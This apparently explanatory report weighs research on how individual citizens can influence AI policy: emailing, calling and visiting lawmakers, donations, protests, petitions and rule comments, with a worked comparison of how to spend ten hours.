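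Dodds was sympathetic, though her concerns often differed from Hutchinson's. She did not agree at the meeting to sign the group's open letter, because she had not yet read it, but she signed it later. Her signature is a documented result from a conversation of less than an hour, but it is a single case, reported by someone who was pleased with how it went, and a sympathetic MP might have signed after an email. PauseAI UK could test whether meetings work better than emails by choosing at random which willing supporters ask for a meeting and which only write.

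### Donations and access

A political donation can make it easier to meet senior people. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It described them as "active political donors" in 64 randomly chosen requests and as "concerned constituents" in the other 127.

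| Most senior person who met them | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were slightly more likely than constituents to get a meeting, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they were over three times as likely to meet a senior official. The numbers are small, with five members of Congress meeting donors and three meeting constituents, so the figure for members themselves is uncertain. The difference in access to chiefs of staff and above is much less likely to be due to chance.

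The emails left out how much anyone had given and to whom. Offices may have hoped for a future donation or taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious. Either way, someone who has given a modest sum to any campaign can truthfully mention it when asking for a meeting.

The experiment provides little evidence about effects on votes. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. The method was not specific to chemicals, so the advantage in access probably applies to AI too. That advantage also helps the other side, since AI executives and investors can donate far more than most people who worry about AI risk.

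### Large protests

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests tend to be biggest where a cause is already popular. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, used the weather to address this problem. On April 15, 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept some people at home, and where it fell was unrelated to local politics. The researchers compared counties where it rained with counties that were equally likely to have rain on that date but stayed dry.

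Counties where it did not rain on the day of the Tea Party's April 2009 rallies had bigger rallies and, afterward, stronger local Tea Party groups. They also cast more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress whose districts had large protests voted more conservatively. Each additional protester seems to have produced more than one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend.

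This method works only if rain affected the election solely through the rallies, which is plausible for one day's weather 18 months earlier. Storms also cover many neighboring counties at once, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties. For AI campaigners, a more important limit is that these rallies helped to launch a movement with wealthy donors and a sympathetic television network. A rally with no organization to join afterward may achieve much less.

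Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted by 1.6 to 2.5% towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Nonviolent protests also got more attention for civil rights in the news and in Congress, particularly when police or white vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, news coverage moved towards crime and disorder.

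Wasow also used rainfall to study the violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. He estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% and probably tipped that year's presidential election. The estimate is uncertain, but even a 1.5% shift could matter in a close election.

### Radical flanks

Some activists think an extreme group helps moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. When the other group used tactics such as destroying property, participants thought the moderates were less radical and supported them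 more.

Extreme tactics had this effect, but extreme demands did not. This is a reason to doubt that calling for a total ban on superintelligence will by itself make a reporting law look moderate to the public, though members of Congress may judge bills differently.

Some evidence of the effect also comes from outside experiments. Social Change Lab surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive climate group, blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group, so something else in the news could have affected both awareness and support.

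These findings are compatible with Wasow's because he measured how people voted, while the other studies measured support for a moderate group. A riot could make a peaceful organization look better and still make its side lose the election. Researchers also described the two groups clearly to participants in the experiments, but the public may not easily distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, a separate group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, or from the Stop the AI Race march. When someone attacked Sam Altman's house, PauseAI had to explain its connection to the suspect, an effect that the theory that radicals help moderates would not predict.

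### What AI protests have achieved

AI protests have been far smaller than the Tea Party rallies, which drew hundreds of thousands of people. The London and San Francisco marches of early 2026 each drew a few hundred at most. The effect of AI protests on voters is unknown, because a few small protests in one or two cities give researchers too little to compare. At this size, the effect is probably close to zero, except through press coverage.

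Small protests can still put pressure on a particular company. In June 2025, about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse it of breaking a safety promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. That August, over 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. Google said it had kept its commitments. The letter is a real result, but contacting politicians may have contributed more to it than the protest did.

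In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, who later organized the Stop the AI Race march, went on hunger strike outside the same office. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier AI if the others did. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi wanted, but Hassabis had long favored international cooperation on AI and may well have given the same answer without the hunger strike.

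Protests may also lead the people who take part to do other work for the cause, and if so, counting the crowd underestimates their value. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics studies on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. She has handed out leaflets and given public talks, and after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic she helped organize an emergency protest asking the British government to act. Ministers proposed their amendment on AI incidents a few weeks later, but they were also responding to attacks on government websites, so nobody can tell whether the protest made any difference.

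### Petitions

Even a petition with millions of signatures can achieve little. In 2019, six million people signed the largest petition on the British Parliament's website, which asked the government to cancel Brexit. MPs debated it, the government refused, and Britain left the European Union the following January. Under Parliament's rules, petitioners are guaranteed only a government response at 10,000 signatures and consideration for a debate at 100,000.

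Petition signatures can have a smaller effect. The political scientist Jack Blumenau found that MPs were more likely to take part in a debate on a petition when it had more support in their own constituency. His study was observational, but the finding fits other evidence that lawmakers pay attention to their own voters. It also supports the Team Human pledge's decision to collect postal codes, since senators can ignore a national total more easily than a list of their own constituents.

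A speech in a debate still matters much less than a vote. Signing a petition takes under a minute, so a lawmaker learns little from it about how much the signer cares. Petitions may be most useful for giving a campaign the names of people it can later ask to call lawmakers. The Brexit experiment suggests that about one in thirty will write to their MP after a single email, though its participants were already committed enough to have joined a campaign.

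### Official consultations

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies usually have to write detailed rules, publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. If the law on escaped models passed, an agency might use this process to decide what counts as an escape. People in Britain will have a similar opportunity, because ministers have promised a consultation on the details of their AI amendment to the cybersecurity bill.

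Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They studied what evidence people gave regulators, and particularly whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. They removed attachments shorter than two pages, which they thought unlikely to have much substance, and copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments. Individuals had written about four-fifths of the 10,452 short comments removed.

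Among the remaining comments, companies cited less evidence than most other organizations. In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as companies, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Individuals included 38% fewer than companies. This is mildly encouraging for safety groups, because companies' knowledge of their own models does not seem to help them submit more evidence. But the study did not test whether the citations changed any policy, and companies have other ways to reach officials.

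Research on subjects other than AI suggests that regulators prefer substantive comments. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued data and technical recommendations. Mass campaigns of identical comments have had little measurable influence on final rules. Susan Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments, but that businesses and others with ample resources have the most influence.

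In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, to show a court that they considered them. Someone who can explain, with a source, why a proposed definition of "escape" would miss a real incident therefore has a better chance of influencing a rule than someone who signs a template comment.

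### The evidence compared

The last column judges how likely the same effect is for AI risk, given how much attention the issue now gets.

| Action | Best evidence | Effect found | How well it transfers to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing a state legislator | Bergan's New Hampshire experiment | Support up about 20 points | Fairly well for obscure state bills, poorly for major votes in Congress |
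| Calling a state legislator | Bergan's Michigan experiment | Support up 11–12 points | The same |
| Giving lawmakers a poll of their district | Butler and Nickerson | Much more likely to vote with constituents | Well, where regulation is popular and a vote is near |
| Briefing lawmakers on a bill's details | Camp and colleagues | None from lobbyists, about 4 points from a staffer | Uncertain, since AI is less familiar to lawmakers |
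| Visiting a lawmaker | Congressional Management Foundation | 97% of staff say visits have some or a lot of influence | Probably well, but the evidence is opinion |
| Mentioning past donations | Kalla and Broockman | Over three times as likely to meet senior officials | Well for access, unknown for votes |
| Peaceful mass protest | Madestam and colleagues, Wasow | Shifts in votes and in lawmakers' behavior | Poorly at the size of AI protests so far |
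| Radical tactics | Simpson and colleagues, Wasow | More support for moderate groups, but violence cost votes | Uncertain, with a serious risk of backlash |
| Signing a petition | Blumenau | MPs more likely to join a debate | Weakly, and better with local signatures |
| Commenting on a proposed rule | Research that Tran and colleagues review | Little from mass comments, some from detailed ones | Fairly well for people with relevant expertise |

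## How should one person decide what to do?

The experiments on calls, emails and visits measured average effects, but people's situations differ. One person may live in the district of an undecided committee chair, while another has a senator who has opposed every AI bill so far. The best action for each person depends on where they vote, what their representative thinks, how many others are doing the same thing, what skills and time they can offer, and how soon a decision is due.

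### The person's own position

Where an American lives matters partly because a bill such as the FRONTIER Act will need some Republican votes in the Senate. A visit to a Republican senator who has shown some interest in AI rules could therefore achieve more than a visit to Ed Markey, who is already promising subpoenas. In the House, it helps to live in the district of someone on the committee that will consider the bill.

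A constituent can check a lawmaker's votes, cosponsored bills and signed statements in perhaps an hour. Undecided lawmakers are the best targets for persuasion. A lawmaker who is already supportive can be asked for something harder, such as proposing an amendment or, in Britain, questioning a minister. Trying to persuade a firm opponent is usually a poor use of ten hours.

The number of other people already getting in touch is harder to judge. By September 2026, 5 Calls, a website that helps people phone Congress, included *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, with a ready-made script, among its 52 issues. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (Craven, 2026) listed AI next to protecting elections in its daily actions for progressive activists. But visible campaigns can produce few messages per office. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a form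 letter that supporters send by text message, had 233 signers, about one for every two House districts. The simplest way to find out is to ask the lawmaker's staff how many people have contacted them about the bill.

A person's skills matter because congressional staff say they value messages about a bill's local effects. A hospital's IT manager can explain what an attack by an escaped AI model would do to the wards, which most people who send form letters cannot. Someone who can spare only an afternoon should probably make one well-prepared contact, but there are better options for someone with a few hours every month.

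### Rob Wiblin's suggestions

Three weeks after the midterms, Rob Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) offered seven projects for people who cannot work on AI risk full time. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He puts talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues first. He then lists speaking out on social media, and writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives. He tells readers to pick one project and start that week.

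Wiblin thinks large majorities already want companies to develop AI more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. If it became the US government's top priority, he argues, stopping a race to superintelligence would be fairly easy, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and are kept at known locations. He may be right about what a determined government could do, but few voters put AI among their top issues, so most of the difficulty is in getting a government to make it a priority.

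#### Does opinion spread through people we trust?

Wiblin favors talking to friends because he thinks people learn which views are reasonable by listening to smart people they trust. A 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané supports part of this. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three. Each student apparently saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong. By the same logic, a person who worries about AI but never mentions it may be reassuring everyone around them.

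The students were strangers, so the experiment does not show that trust matters. Robert Bond and colleagues ran a better test of that on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US midterms, randomly assigning 61 million users to see different reminders to vote. A plain reminder had no detectable effect on turnout, but one that also showed the faces of friends who had voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points and made the users' close friends slightly more likely to vote too.

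These effects were real but tiny, and they concerned an act that most people already approved of. Wiblin's approach depends on friends changing how much importance people give AI, which is harder. He says a cascade of people speaking up has already shifted attitudes, but the summer's incidents and the news about them could explain much of this. Talking to friends is still a sensible first step because it takes almost no effort, and it is how most people would find the other volunteers that a larger effort needs.

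#### Do politicians fear blame for a disaster?

Wiblin also argues that politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster if they were warned and had an obvious chance to act. The historical evidence for this is mixed. A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace's (2021) essay on how people react to danger, listed COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming as cases in which people failed to act together in advance. The night before Challenger broke apart, engineers had warned against launching it.

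Voters may be part of the reason governments underprepare for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters, but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who understood how voters respond would have a strong electoral reason to spend on relief but little electoral reason to prevent a disaster.

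A warning puts a politician at more risk of blame if it is on record and asks for something specific. If a constituent writes that AI could kill everyone, the senator can later say that nobody could have known what to do. That excuse is harder to make if the letter arrived two weeks before a committee vote and asked for a three-day deadline for reporting escaped models. Anyone relying on Wiblin's argument should put a specific request in writing and ask for a written reply.

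#### Posting on social media

The case for posting is weaker. Wiblin says someone is paying for large numbers of fake accounts that oppose AI regulation, and that ordinary people should post their real views to correct the impression this gives journalists and officials. He does not know who is behind the accounts, and infers that they probably work from how much time journalists and officials spend on X. But if fake accounts are as common as he thinks, a senator's aide cannot easily tell whether a genuine post comes from a voter in the state, a problem that an email with a home address avoids.

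### Acting alone or joining a group

A person can follow the first three of Wiblin's suggestions on their own. The political scientist Hahrie Han has studied why some groups get their members to do much more than that. Her book *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares more and less active local chapters of two national American associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists.

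Han distinguishes mobilizing from organizing. A group that mobilizes makes an action as easy as possible and asks as many people as it can to do it. A group that organizes gives people responsibility for part of the work, trains them and connects them to each other, so that they can lead and recruit others. For the law on escaped models, a mobilizer would send 5,000 people a link to a form email. An organizer would ask one of them to find five neighbors, arrange a meeting with their representative and report back.

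The most active chapters did both. Han's comparison cannot rule out that they were more active because they had more talented leaders, but she also ran three field experiments, published in 2016. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when a group's contact with them was more personal.

Joining a group may also do more than acting alone repeatedly, because staff in one office soon stop learning anything new from the same person. A tenth email from one constituent still represents one voter. A group can spread its members across many offices and keep them ready to respond to an unpredictable incident.

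#### Which groups want volunteers

Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying to organize in Han's sense. According to *Announcing Humans in Control*, paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams in what the group calls a "snowflake" model. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, has been the director since August. Humans in Control particularly wants students, parents and people in small cities or rural areas who can give time regularly.

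The group says it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay, take on real responsibility and keep teams going without close supervision. Those are the right things to measure. A newcomer to any group could ask how many of the people who joined six months ago are still active, and what the newcomer would be running by next month.

Gates has since left the leadership and compiled a wider list of groups in November. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), most groups wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked their claims. The entries are useful for learning what a group wants, but they are weak evidence that it is effective. Gates thinks grassroots groups have received far less money than other parts of AI safety, and that the shortage makes them too cautious to act when they have an opportunity. Gates also thinks more money would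 help within weeks. As a founder of one of these groups, Gates could be expected to think so, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

A small donation probably makes more difference to such a group than to an election campaign. Hashim and Irwin described AI safety super PACs as a major funding force by October 2026, and groups that wanted more regulation spent about $44 million on the elections. A $2,000 gift would have increased that spending by about 0.0045%. Humans in Control said in a funding proposal that starting a campus chapter usually costs about the same amount. Nobody yet knows what a chapter achieves, but it might not exist without the gift.

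Joining a group also means working for its demands. Humans in Control wants an international agreement against building AI that people cannot control. In Britain, PauseAI UK has asked for a law on companies' liability. Pull The Plug wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, according to its *About Us* page. An assembly might call for strict rules on frontier AI or spend its time on jobs and copyright.

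Some people already belong to a suitable organization. The American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America are among the organizations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. A teacher could ask her union branch to invite the local representative to discuss the declaration. The branch already has members, a meeting room and probably a relationship with the representative, which a new AI group would need months to acquire.

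#### A proposal called Firebell

In *Memo*, Katja Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell. People would join by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. They would then "make noise" to attract more members, for example by hosting dinners, telling politicians or ringing bells across a city at 8 p.m. The group would have a private forum, a shared collection of guides and possibly a leaderboard of top recruiters.

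This could help with the problem of the smoke-filled room by showing people that others are alarmed. Grace expects a simple statement to keep the message from drifting. But recruiting members whose main job is to recruit more members is closer to mobilizing than organizing, and a leaderboard would reward the number of recruits. A senator who heard the bells also wouldn't know which bill the ringers wanted. Grace was still asking for feedback in late November, so the plan may change.

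### Ten hours, spent three ways

Suppose an American has ten hours to spend, their representative in the House is undecided about the law on escaped models, and a vote is a year away. They could prepare for and hold one meeting with the representative, organize form emails, or try to recruit two long-term volunteers for a local group.

One person could not fill ten hours by sending form emails, because each constituent has only one representative and the office would probably count repeated copies as one. Assume instead that the person spends the ten hours getting 40 neighbors to send one email each, at 15 minutes per neighbor.

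The figures below are all guesses at how many percentage points each action adds to the chance that a lawmaker supports the law, though the experiments give some idea of scale. The high figure for emails is about a sixth of the effect of phone calls in Michigan, because Congress gets far more messages. The low figure for a meeting is close to zero because briefings by lobbyists had no detectable effect.

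The value of the recruits depends on how many extra hours they give, meaning hours they would not have given anyway. Assume that they use every ten hours as productively as the person would have used the original ten on a meeting:

*points from recruiting = (extra hours ÷ 10) × points from one meeting*

- In the low case, each recruit attends one two-hour event and leaves, giving 4 extra hours in total.
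- In the middle case, one recruit stays for a year at five hours a month. There is a 50% chance that this person would have joined without being asked, so the 60 hours count as 30.
- In the high case, both stay for a year and neither would have joined otherwise, giving 120 hours.

| Ten hours spent on | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meeting with the representative | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Getting 40 form emails sent | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 |
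| Trying to recruit two lasting volunteers | 0.04 | 3 | 60 |

The 60 points would be spread over as many as 12 lawmakers, and the figure is the product of two optimistic guesses, so it is a poor basis for planning. The low and middle columns are more useful. Recruiting beats the meeting in the middle column but loses in the low one.

The effect of a meeting appears in both rows and cancels out, so it does not decide which option is better. Recruiting is better only if the two recruits together give more than ten useful extra hours. One can therefore compare the options by counting how often volunteers turn up, even though nobody has measured what a meeting with a member of Congress achieves. If the recruit in the middle case spent half of those hours in the group's own meetings, the result would fall to 1.5 points and recruiting would be only slightly better.

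The date of the vote matters for the same reason. In the middle case, the recruits give an average of 2.5 extra hours a month, so recruiting takes four months to catch up with the meeting. If the vote were a month away, recruiting would add only 0.25 points.

Form emails rank last in every column, but that ranking depends on the bill being in Congress. On an obscure bill in a small state legislature, like the one in the New Hampshire experiment, 40 emails could easily have more effect than a meeting.

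### Timing the effort

Given the four-month delay, it probably makes sense to recruit soon after an election and lobby later. An American who begins in December 2026 could have an active team by April 2027, when the new committees should be holding hearings. That is well before Congress finishes its annual defense bill in December. There is no point in building a relationship with representatives who lost in November, and meetings are more useful from February, once members know their committees.

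In *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, published on election day, Austin McCoy (2026) addressed a similar argument to people organizing against AI companies. He called the midterms just the start and pointed to labor struggles and grassroots coalitions as models.

The next good electoral opportunity is the 2028 presidential primaries. Humans in Control is building teams in states likely to vote early, where volunteers can attend candidates' events and ask what they would do about AI. Candidates are still forming their positions at that stage, and in a crowded field they have reason to listen to small groups. Humans in Control wants the winner to take executive action on AI in early 2029. That may be too late, given Gates's own view that the time left to slow AI down is probably short. The group answers that it can redirect its trained people and local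 relationships to a new target if events move faster.

Britain's next general election may not come until 2029, so the government's consultation on its AI amendment is better to plan around. An incident could come before any of these dates, so it is worth having a short letter ready and knowing which aide handles technology.

### Can one person make any difference?

The forum post *How can average people contribute to AI safety?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research. He wrote that most people are "acutely aware of AI but powerless", and that only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military influence its course.

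Wiblin replies that the public as a whole could have even more influence than the companies. This is true but doesn't help one person decide whether to join in, because their choice will have almost no effect on whether the crowd succeeds. A better guide is the small chance that their own effort changes the result. If a meeting adds one percentage point to the chance that a lawmaker supports the bill, and there is a one in 50 chance that a single vote decides it, ten hours of work have a one in 5,000 chance of producing a national law. Someone who thinks the law would prevent serious harm could reasonably consider that a good use of a weekend. The chance is so much smaller for a form email on a famous bill that Hobbhahn is close to right.

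### What if a non-specialist backs a bad policy?

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, attacks the specialists. She imagines that the government had paid eccentric bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people, instead of asking aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets. She argues that regulation works best when it is slow and boring, and when experienced people base it on realistic risks.

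A volunteer can accept much of this and still support the law requiring reports of escaped models. Aviation safety relies heavily on reports of accidents and near misses, and the law would give AI regulators similar records. It would be useful even if extinction from AI turned out to be impossible. A permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder for a non-specialist to judge, because it depends heavily on a definition that experts dispute.

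Humans in Control lists the risk that volunteers will promote policies that do nothing about loss of control, and tries to prevent this with training and agreed messages. Someone acting alone doesn't have these safeguards, but can reduce the risk by asking for a hearing or for independent evaluation, and leaving policy drafting to professionals. They should also read the strongest criticism of a bill before asking anyone to vote for it.

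### Would the time be better spent elsewhere?

An engineer who could work on AI safety full time would probably do more good that way than by visiting Congress, and Wiblin also recommends that people switch jobs if they can. Someone who earns $50 an hour could work ten extra hours and give away $500 before tax, a quarter of what it costs to start a campus chapter. People who think catastrophe from AI is very unlikely may have better causes to support.

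But money and expertise cannot replace every kind of political work. A researcher can pay someone to design a leaflet, but she has to attend a constituent meeting with her MP herself. Such meetings take a few hours a year and need not interrupt her career. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, another forum post, suggests that coordinating public action around specific policy windows may even do more good than additional research if little time remains, although it is less prestigious. That is more plausible in the weeks before a committee vote than when nothing is pending, so she could reasonably do research for most of the year and take a day off when the bill comes up.
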